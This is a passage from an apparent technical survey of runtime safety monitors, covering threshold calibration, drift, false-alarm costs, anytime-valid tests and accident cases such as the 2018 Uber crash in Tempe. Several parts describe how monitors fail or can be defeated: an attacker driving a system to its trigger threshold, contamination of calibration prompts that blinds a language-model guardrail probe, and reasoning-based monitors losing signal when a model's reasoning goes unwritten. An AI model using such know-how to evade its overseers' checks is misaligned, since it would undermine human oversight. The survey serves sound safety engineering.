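where v is the bound on the noise, τ is the trigger threshold and τ₀ is the highest load at which the policy should be free to operate. The margin γ measures how clearly a safety-relevant difference between two states still shows in the readings after removing the worst 2q channels. In one of Al-Eryani's examples, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the monitor can tolerate noise of up to about 0.046. Above that level, some harmless states look dangerous and the monitor starts the fallback for nothing.

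If γ falls to zero, the range of possible states has no limit and the system stays in fallback permanently. An attacker can also trigger the fallback by driving the system to the threshold, and no monitor that reads only these channels can prevent this. The set-valued monitor therefore turns a hidden safety failure into a visible loss of service, much as the conformal shield turned failures into stuck runs. This is a good trade-off for a mobile network, where the fallback is a simpler way of sharing traffic, but a worse one for a machine that cannot stop safely.

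### Monitors that read messages

Some monitors check whether several sources agree, but this doesn't help if the sources share a false input. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scores five software agents by how well each one's reports match what the others would expect. One agent's score fell from 1.00 to 0.02 when it reported something wrong. But when corrupted measurements misled the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network became overloaded at step 16. Each agent had drawn the correct conclusion from the readings it received. This kind of monitor needs at least one source that the attacker can't influence, such as a hardware counter.

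Many monitors for language models rely on text the model produces, including its visible reasoning. If a model solves a problem without writing down its reasoning, these monitors have less to check.

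## Miscalibrated thresholds and false alarms

A monitor with accurate and timely readings can still intervene at the wrong moments if its trigger threshold is wrong. For a braking car, engineers can calculate the threshold in metres from the car's speed and braking power. Many learned monitors output a score without a physical unit, such as how unusual a camera image looks, so engineers have to set the threshold from past data. If the scores later drift, the same threshold produces a different rate of alarms.

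### Setting a threshold from past runs

A common way to set the threshold uses only runs in which the policy succeeded. The engineer records the highest score in each run and picks a threshold that few of these scores exceed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes such a method, which sets the threshold at about the 95th percentile of these scores to limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs.

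Setting the threshold from each run's highest score accounts for the many checks in a run. If the engineer instead set it at the 95th percentile of all individual scores, a run with 100 independent checks would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm.

The resulting guarantee covers only successful runs in conditions like those of the calibration runs, and it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for robots, then keeps the same threshold for altered tasks, where only experiments can show how well the threshold works.

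### A good ranking with the wrong alarm rate

Researchers often judge a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The measure doesn't involve a threshold, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged.

Take an invented monitor whose scores for safe cases follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for dangerous cases have a mean of 4 and the same spread. The AUROC is 0.998, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. If all the scores then drift together, the AUROC stays at 0.998 while the errors change:

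| Drift in every score | Safe cases that set off an alarm | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | under 0.01% | 63% |
| −1 | 0.04% | 25% |
| 0 | 1% | 4.7% |
| +1 | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| +2 | 37% | 0.01% |

Downward drift is more dangerous than upward drift, which is a nuisance that people notice quickly. People can easily mistake downward drift for an improvement because the false alarms stop. The miss rate also rises faster as downward drift grows, by 20 percentage points for the first unit and 38 for the second.

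Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in language models. Their monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags harmful prompts. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version without changing the probe. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test.

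A health check based on AUROC would therefore have missed the problem. Shire and Kim also tested probes at other layers of the models. Among the tests in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved, the AUROC check flagged 2%, while a check that estimated the false alarm rate from stored harmless prompts flagged 92%. The second check also correctly passed 90% of the other tests.

The repair takes little compute. Running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the threshold again brought the average false alarm rate back to within 4% of its target. But the stored prompts then need protection from tampering. With 1,000 of them and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim contaminated the set so that 1% of it was high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

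Even without drift, a monitor can be good at ranking anomalies above normal inputs but still miss most of them at its alarm threshold. On one set of computer logs, the anomaly detector in *RankShift* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.983 but found only 21% of anomalies at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. An engineer needs to know the rates of missed anomalies and false alarms at the threshold the system will use.

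### New policies and new surroundings

Retraining the policy can invalidate a threshold, just as it can change a monitor's coverage. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds an allowance to the safety margin at each update. If calibration under the old policy gave a margin of 2 metres, and the update can increase the relevant error by at most half a metre, the new margin is 2.5 metres. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of allowance. Both methods need a limit on how much the update can change the error, and that limit is hard to justify for a large neural network.

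Recalibrating on fresh data avoids the extra misses caused by an outdated threshold. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulated replacing one language model with a smaller one, with a target miss rate of 10%. Calibrating on the new model's scores gave a miss rate of 8.9%, compared with 15.4% using the old model's scores.

Engineers can also prepare for changes in the surroundings before they happen. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) reran robot policies with distracting objects and reworded instructions, then used these runs to train and calibrate a failure detector. On a real robot arm running a policy called π0, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over nine threshold settings. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures found. Both scores are below the 0.73 that a detector would get by calling every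 run a failure.

### Fallback-Safe MPC's bound on missed faults

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* calibrates its monitor on faults instead of successes, so its guarantee limits missed faults. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which the conformal shield also uses to produce its sets of possible states. MPC is model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead and replans at every step.

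The main test was a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated its position from camera images, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. Calibration worked as follows:

1. The researchers defined a fault as an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position.
2. They ran the aircraft 100 times in varied weather, with a supervisor that knew the true position and started the fallback at the first fault.
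3. For each run with a fault, they recorded the anomaly score at that moment. The score measured how badly a second network reproduced the camera image, which it does worse for unfamiliar scenes.
4. In later runs, the monitor started the fallback once the current score was higher than a small share of the recorded ones. That share was the chosen tolerance for missed faults.

With 99 recorded faults and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest recorded score. If a new fault resembles the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among them, so it has about a 5% chance of being too low to trigger the fallback.

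The proven bound allows for a limited sample and for changed conditions:

probability of missing a fault ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

Here δ is the chosen tolerance and n is the number of calibration runs in which a fault occurred. D is the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions of the aircraft's state, its estimated state and the anomaly score at the first fault. This is the largest difference in the probability of any one event between the two distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

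With δ = 0.05, n = 99 and no change in conditions, the bound is 0.05 + 0.01, or 0.06. A distance of 0.2 raises it to 0.26, more than four times as high. Collecting more data reduces only the 0.01 term.

D is also the hardest term to know. The researchers prove that D is zero if the weather and other conditions keep the same distribution and the calibration runs use the same controller with a perfect supervisor. Otherwise, they say, nobody can bound D tightly without further assumptions. Runs with faults can also be scarce, and an engineer needs more than 19 of them to guarantee a total miss rate of 5%, because with fewer the monitor has to trigger all the time.

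In 900 test runs under the same mix of weather, the miss rate stayed below the bound at every tolerance. False alarms were close to zero even when the total limit on misses was 5%. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. These results support the method in the conditions it was calibrated for, but the runs didn't cover what happens as D grows.

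### A smooth bound above a steep curve

The bound loosens gradually, by 0.01 for every 0.01 of distance, but the actual miss rate can jump. Suppose anomaly scores at the moment of a fault are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.52, and the threshold is 0.501. The monitor then misses 5% of faults. If dirt on the lens lowers every score by 0.01, the monitor misses 55% of faults, and if the dirt lowers every score by 0.019, it misses all of them.

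The bound still holds here, because the same dirt raises D to 0.5 and then to 0.95. But D doesn't measure the amount of dirt, since a barely visible film can move the scores across the threshold and raise D most of the way from 0 to 1. If the scores had been spread between 0.50 and 0.90, the same film would have added only about five percentage points to the miss rate.

D can also grow without a loss of safety. If the dirt raised the scores, conditions would differ just as much from calibration, but the monitor would miss fewer faults and raise more false alarms. The bound therefore isn't a response curve. To get one, an engineer has to plot the measured miss rate against the physical fault. The engineer can also check how tightly the scores cluster near the threshold to see where a jump is likely.

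### When most alarms are false

When failures are rare, a monitor with a low false alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms, because the rate counts false alarms per successful run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives figures for a monitor of software agents that raises an alarm in 10% of successful runs. If 5% of runs fail, 25% of its alarms are correct, but if 1% fail, only 6% are correct. In 1,000 runs with ten failures, such a monitor catches about six of the failures and raises 99 false alarms.

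An improved policy fails less often, so a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false even if the monitor's error rates stay the same. People tend to suppress alarms that are nearly always false. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how often the policy fails and on the drawbacks and benefits of intervening.

### What an alarm can still rescue

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated that number for simulated robot arms. They tested two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. From 1,562 ordinary attempts at tabletop tasks, 262 of which failed, they created 128,340 branches to see what would have happened if the robot had responded differently:

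1. They ran each attempt for up to 220 steps and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps.
2. They returned to a saved state and ran it forward several times with small random disturbances. In some branches the policy simply continued. In others the arm first froze, sometimes put down what it was holding, and backed away before the policy resumed.
3. They counted the branches that completed the task before the original deadline and made a deliberately low estimate of the chance of success.

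The recoverability horizon is the last saved state from which at least one available response has an estimated 50% or greater chance of success. It resembles the edge of the recoverable set, except that success means finishing the task rather than avoiding harm.

The horizon depends on the response. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the altered tasks in the main experiment. If the policy could only continue, 14 of these failures had a recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 44. With the recovery manoeuvre, 33 had a recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 64. The manoeuvre was not always better than continuing. For π0.5, continuing and the manoeuvre could each rescue 25 of 55 failures, but the median horizon was step 90 for continuing and step 70 for the manoeuvre. In two tests with a deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT, the manoeuvre rescued fewer failures than continuing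 did.

Alarms often came too late. When continuing was the only response, each monitor's alarm came after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both. But in the OpenVLA-OFT tests, alarms at random times were also late in about 73% of recoverable failures. Much of the lateness occurs because the robot passes the horizon early, so late alarms are weak evidence that a particular monitor is slow.

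### The break-even false alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked when it is worth stopping the robot at an alarm, resetting the scene and starting again. They measured all penalties in resets and set the penalty per step so that a typical successful attempt adds up to 0.1 resets.

A correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have wasted before the deadline, because a failed attempt needs a reset anyway. If a failed attempt lasts T_f steps, the alarm comes at step t_d, and each step saved is worth c, the alarm saves c(T_f − t_d).

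A false alarm adds a reset and a complete new attempt, but saves the time the interrupted attempt still needed. If that attempt would have finished at step T_s and the alarm came at step t_fa, the net cost is 1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa), where C is the average cost of completing a task without a monitor.

Let p be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor detects, and f the share of otherwise successful attempts that it interrupts. Savings and costs are equal when

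p × d × c(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

Solving for f gives the break-even false alarm rate:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, an ideal detector that recognised every failure at step 0 would save 220 steps per failure, equivalent to 0.23 resets. A false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, so one false alarm cancels the savings from more than five perfect detections. About 13.7% of attempts fail, which leaves 6.3 successful attempts for each failure. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.23 / (1.24 × 6.3), or 2.9%. The reported range is 2.8% to 3.3% for this policy and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms happen.

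Real monitors break even at much lower false alarm rates. One simple monitor raised an alarm when the arm had not moved far for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, it detected 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133, so its break-even false alarm rate was 1.0%. The researchers had set its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, and in testing it interrupted 7.25% of successful attempts. Using it required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening.

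A learned monitor that read the policy's internal activations did worse. The researchers also set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but it interrupted 26.5% of successful attempts, averaged over three training runs, and added 0.50 resets per task. Its scores separated failures from successes well, so the main problem was the threshold, which was probably wrong because the test used different tasks from those used to set up the monitor.

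Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluated their real monitors with five common measures of detection and timing, and the results were favourable in 61 of 75 cases. But when they compared the monitors' cost with that of never intervening, the results were favourable in none of 15 cases. The discrepancy arose partly because every failed attempt ran until the deadline. A score that only counted how long an attempt lasted therefore had a perfect AUROC, even though it couldn't have warned anyone in time.

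### How far the result depends on the costs

The limit of 2.0% to 3.3% applies to these weights and failure rates, and it changes a lot with either. If the time for a typical successful attempt counts as 0.5 resets instead of 0.1, the same formula gives the ideal detector a break-even rate of about 11% with OpenVLA-OFT. The simple monitor, however, did worse than never intervening at all four time weights the researchers tried, by 0.09 resets per task at the lowest weight and 0.06 at the highest.

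The cost model also leaves out harm. Every failure in the experiment was a timeout, so a missed failure wasted time but broke nothing. If each failure also did damage worth one reset, and an early stop prevented that damage, the ideal detector's break-even rate would rise from 2.9% to about 14%. With damage worth ten resets, it would rise to about 57%. False alarms are therefore far more acceptable in a car that brakes to avoid a person than in a robot that stacks bowls, provided that unnecessary braking is safe.

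The limit also rises when failures are more frequent. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened OpenVLA-OFT until it failed in 34% of attempts, the learned monitor saved up to 0.04 resets per task. Using the recovery manoeuvre, a gentler response than a reset, cut the monitors' extra overhead by a factor of 3 to 13. Even so, with the two stronger policies, no monitor clearly reduced overhead compared with having none.

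An engineer can redo the calculation for another system using only ordinary logs and a value for each outcome. The false alarm rate compared with f* should be the one measured on new data, because the target used to set the threshold can be far below it, as the learned monitor's 5% target was.

### Guarantees that hold at every moment

While a system runs, some monitors repeatedly test whether it has changed since calibration. If an ordinary statistical test has a 5% false alarm rate, that rate holds for only one look at the data. A monitor that repeats the test often enough will eventually raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a common rolling test to evaluations of language models and got false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

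An anytime-valid monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks. It keeps a running value that grows with evidence of a change. Suppose that a system should fail in at most 5% of cases. The value starts at 1. The monitor multiplies it by 4 after each failure and by 0.842 after each success. If the failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1

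so the value has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then gives the value at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor raises an alarm at 20, or in general at 1/α for a false alarm limit of α.

However, the evidence takes time to build up. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates the detection time by dividing the logarithm of 1/α by the average evidence per observation. If the failure rate in the example jumps to 20%, each case adds an average of 0.14 to the logarithm of the value, which has to reach 3.0, so detection takes about 21 cases. If the rate rises only to 8%, each case adds an average of just 0.008, even with multipliers chosen for that rate, and detection takes about 370 cases.

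deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated a monitor that did not know the size of the change in advance. Each of 2,000 streams contained 2,000 cases, and the failure rate rose from 2% halfway through. When it rose to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after 55 cases on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of streams, with an average delay of 490 cases. The true average delay for the small change is longer still, because the other streams ended before any alarm.

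The monitor therefore prevented most of the harm from the large change but little from the small one. After an alarm, a fallback with a 1% failure rate took over, which cut the average number of failures per stream from 220 to 41 after the large change, but only from 100 to 84 after the small one. The fallback prevented an average of 0.19 failures per task it handled in the first case and 0.07 in the second, so switching to it was worthwhile only if this reduction outweighed its drawbacks per task.

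*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a detection guarantee in which the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the violation's size. Halving the violation roughly quadruples that number. In the paper's simulations, all three monitors detected a 20% weakening of the controller in all 50 runs. None detected a 5% weakening in more than 19 runs, although the violation was present at every step. A small loss of control can therefore continue for a long time without an alarm.

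### Trading the guarantee for speed

A designer can get earlier alarms by accepting a weaker limit on false ones. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, tested this on a simulated robot arm. They rotated the arm's commands or pushed its hand, and an alarm locked the joints. An "impatient" threshold starts low and rises during the run, while a "patient" one starts high and falls. The table shows how often the arm left its permitted workspace in 180 faulty runs:

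| Monitor | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Patient threshold | 10% | 36% |
| Constant threshold | 10% | 22% |
| Impatient threshold | 27% | 11% |

The impatient threshold was the best choice here because no fault-free run set off an alarm. It still missed some of the fastest accidents, including runs in which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. An anytime-valid monitor is better suited to detecting a gradual loss of performance than to preventing a sudden collision.

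### When the guarantee does not apply

The limit on false alarms depends on assumptions about the data, and real data often break them. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used an anytime-valid monitor to decide when forecasting models should adapt to changes in electricity, traffic and weather data. The monitor's limit depends on the assumption that the order of the scores carries no information while nothing is changing. With a 5% limit, at most about seven of the 135 runs on real data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial scores that met the assumption, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs.

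The monitor also affected the scores it later read, because each alarm changed how the forecasting model learned. When Han and Qu ran the complete system on artificial data with no drift, it raised alarms in all 60 runs. On the weather data, repeated alarms kept the model in its fast-adapting mode through a brief disturbance, and its peak error was 12 times that of the same model without the monitor. They recommend running the whole system on data known to contain no change and counting the alarms before relying on the guarantee.

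## Accidents in which a monitor was partly disabled

Engineers sometimes weaken a monitor on purpose to reduce false alarms. For this reason, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group programmed its self-driving test cars to wait one second before responding to any emergency that called for hard braking. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, and the employee at the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone.

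### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The car was about 107 metres away when its sensors first detected the woman. It was travelling at almost exactly 20 metres per second, the speed of the example car that meets a broken-down van. Its records show what happened next:

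| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
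| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room to steer around; the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | The wait ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow down gently |
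| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Bicycle | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the software did not predict her path across it. It predicted each object's path from the object's past positions and a goal typical of its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane was usually assigned the goal of following that lane. An unknown object was assigned no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software also discarded her past positions, which showed that she was moving sideways. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

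Uber later simulated the crash with newer software that kept the past positions. In the simulation, the car recognised a crossing pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### What happened to each layer of protection

The prediction errors occurred in the software that drove the car, which corresponds to the policy. The first monitor, a check for imminent collisions, relied on the same predictions and was therefore slow. It identified the emergency 4.4 seconds after the first detection, when the recorded speeds imply that about 22 metres remained. The Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it covered while brake pressure built up. The car was therefore already at the edge of the recoverable set when the monitor identified the emergency.

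The automatic braking that should have followed was miscalibrated. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It then braked as hard as those two limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

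These rules made hard braking almost impossible in a real emergency. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second has 28 metres left in which to stop, so it needs to brake at 7.1 metres per second squared. A second later it has 8 metres left and needs to brake at 24 metres per second squared, which no ordinary car can do. Unless the hazard has moved away, the software will calculate that it can't prevent the collision, and it will not brake hard.

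Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough to prevent the collision in Tempe. With the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. A rough calculation suggests that it would still have hit the woman, at 50 to 55 km/h instead of 63. Uber also had to relax the limit and let the car brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It made all three changes after the crash.

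Uber told the investigators it had introduced the wait because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. In the preceding year and a half, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the wait, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before the crash.

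The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake was disabled whenever Uber's system drove. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its system switched on, varying the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was near the top of the speed range in which the system could respond to pedestrians, so the real system might have done worse. But in a separate track test with a dummy, a standard XC90 avoided the collision or slowed down a lot.

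In Volvo's simulation, the brake came on 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Much of the Volvo system's advantage came from braking immediately and hard. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority, so that both systems could run together.

The operator, who was the last monitor, looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and start braking.

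Even an attentive operator might not have been able to act during the one-second wait, because the car gave no signal when the wait began. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had alerted the operator that it was about to stop driving itself, and she had taken control three seconds later.

### Why the losses combined

Each layer relied on another that was already weak. The software withheld braking because the operator was supposed to act. The operator was supervising a system that had driven her around the same route 73 times, and the NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures when automation rarely fails. The same company had weakened all these layers, so its decisions were a common cause of failure, which multiplying the layers' separate failure probabilities does not account for.

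Uber had also removed a second operator who might have noticed. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two operators, but the company then gave both jobs to one so that it could run more cars. Supervisors could review video of the operators but rarely did. When they did so in the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules.

Redundancy hid the loss of these safety layers. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and most trips presented no hazard that required the missing layers. An attentive operator alone could probably have prevented a collision with a pedestrian like this one, and the Volvo's automatic brake alone might have too. Harm would therefore change little as layers were lost, until the last useful one was gone. The car's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a check for broken components would have found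 nothing wrong.

The NTSB's final report also corrects its preliminary report of May 2018. The preliminary report put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds, while the final report puts them at 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. More importantly, the preliminary report repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving, and it said the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report shows that the computer could brake fairly hard, but only under the restrictive rules above, and that it sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact.

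### The fuel emergency on G-VATL

Two older aviation cases show similar failures in conventional systems. Neither involved a learned policy.

On February 8, 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 (registration G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London with 311 people on board when one of its four engines stopped. The tank that fed the engine was empty, although other tanks still held more than 25 tonnes of fuel. A few minutes later a second engine began to lose power. The crew opened valves that let the engines share fuel, the second engine recovered, and the aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

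Barnett (2007), in *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL*, investigated the incident for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Two computers managed the fuel, with one acting as master. They moved fuel between the tanks and sent warnings if something went wrong. Automatic transfers stopped about three hours after take-off. The first warning should have appeared within minutes, almost eight hours before the engine stopped, and four more should have followed. None did, because several safeguards failed:

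1. The master computer probably lost its outputs, so it could neither move fuel nor send warnings.
2. The second computer should have taken over. The computers compared scores of their own health to decide which was master, and the second one's score was probably worse.
3. A separate processor inside the master should have shut it down when it failed to send a low-fuel warning. A programming error had removed that ability.
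4. Separate electronics could also detect low fuel. The aircraft's warning computers ignored this backup signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and one still seemed to be working.

A complete failure of both fuel computers would have been safer than this partial one, because the crew would have received a warning that both had failed and the backup signal would have worked. More degradation therefore doesn't always mean more harm, and testing a monitor only when it is fully working and when it is completely off can miss the worst case in between.

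False alarms had also made the fuel computers' fault messages less useful. Barnett found that crews on this type of aircraft could expect a fault message on about half their flights, usually because two processors had drifted out of step. Maintenance staff largely ignored these messages, and Airbus advised that no further investigation was needed if a reset worked. On G-VATL, the crew reset both computers before departure. A new fault message appeared shortly after take-off, and this time the reset failed, but the displayed instructions called for no action.

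The pilots were a weak monitor for this fault too. They opened the fuel page six times after the transfers stopped, never for more than about 12 seconds. The total amount of fuel was correct, and nobody required them to check how it was distributed. Even after they started moving fuel by hand, they doubted the transfer was working, because the arrows that should have shown it depended on the failed master.

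Barnett could not establish the original fault. Both computers passed their bench tests, and their memories kept only the last eight faults of the flight, so later faults had overwritten the evidence. His explanation of the first two steps is therefore an inference, though the programming error and the rule about the backup signal are certain. He recommended that the backup signal trigger a warning whatever the state of the other computers. In September 2006 the European Aviation Safety Agency issued an *Airworthiness Directive* on modifying both the fuel control system and the warning computers.

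### The upset of flight 903

The monitoring on American Airlines flight 903 acted when it shouldn't have, whereas on G-VATL it failed to act. On May 12, 1997, the Airbus A300 levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. The automatic throttle was not engaged, though the pilots believed it was holding their speed. The aircraft slowed, stalled, rolled steeply left and right, and fell more than 3,000 feet before the crew recovered. One passenger was seriously injured.

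During the upset, the main flight displays went blank for two to three seconds, according to the captain. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains that the computers behind the displays checked for unreliable data by measuring how fast the readings changed. If the aircraft appeared to roll faster than 40 degrees per second, the computers restarted and tested themselves. Flight 903 really was rolling that fast, so the check removed accurate information when the pilots needed it.

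The threshold probably worked well in ordinary flight, where such a fast roll would almost always mean a bad reading. Airbus told the investigators that nobody had reported a restart during an upset before. The false alarm rate over ordinary flights would therefore have been close to zero, even though a false alarm was almost certain in any upset with a fast enough roll. Engineers need to measure the false alarm rate of a check like this separately in emergencies.

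The aircraft also had a slow safeguard, a limiter that reduced how far the rudder could move as the aircraft sped up, because large movements at high speed can overload the tail. When the NTSB re-examined the flight after the crash of another A300, flight 587, it found that the limiter could keep up with speed increases of only about 2.4 knots per second in the relevant range, but during the upset the speed rose by up to 10 knots per second. The rudder exceeded its intended limit for about 20 seconds, twice by about 8 degrees. Strong pressure on the pedals could slow the limiter further, and pilots are more likely to press hard in an emergency.

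The blank displays did not cause the upset. The official finding, reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (1997), blames the crew for letting the speed fall and for recovering from the stall incorrectly. Rushby instead describes the recovery as one from a spin. The case shows that a monitor can take away information during an emergency, but not that the accident would have been milder if the displays had stayed on.

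### Cars that may not detect their own poor vision

A current US investigation concerns a monitor in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver. The monitor is software that should detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, Tesla introduced this software when it stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone.

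In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. In March 2026, it upgraded this to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The regulator suspects that the software fails to detect a degraded state in poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to a passage quoted in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall* (Briefly), in the crashes the regulator had reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

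An alert that late may be of little use, because the driver needs time to respond. The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes* reports that the regulator wants to find out whether the system can alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". Tesla has developed an update, but it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

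The investigation has not established a defect. On July 2, 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). One question concerns a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. A silent alert could be less annoying but easier to miss, and Tesla's reason for the change isn't public.

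On the same day, the regulator closed a separate evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). An unnecessary stop can still be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted its explanations from the public reports, so outsiders can't tell whether a monitor stopped the cars, or even whether the assistance system did.

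### What the accidents have in common

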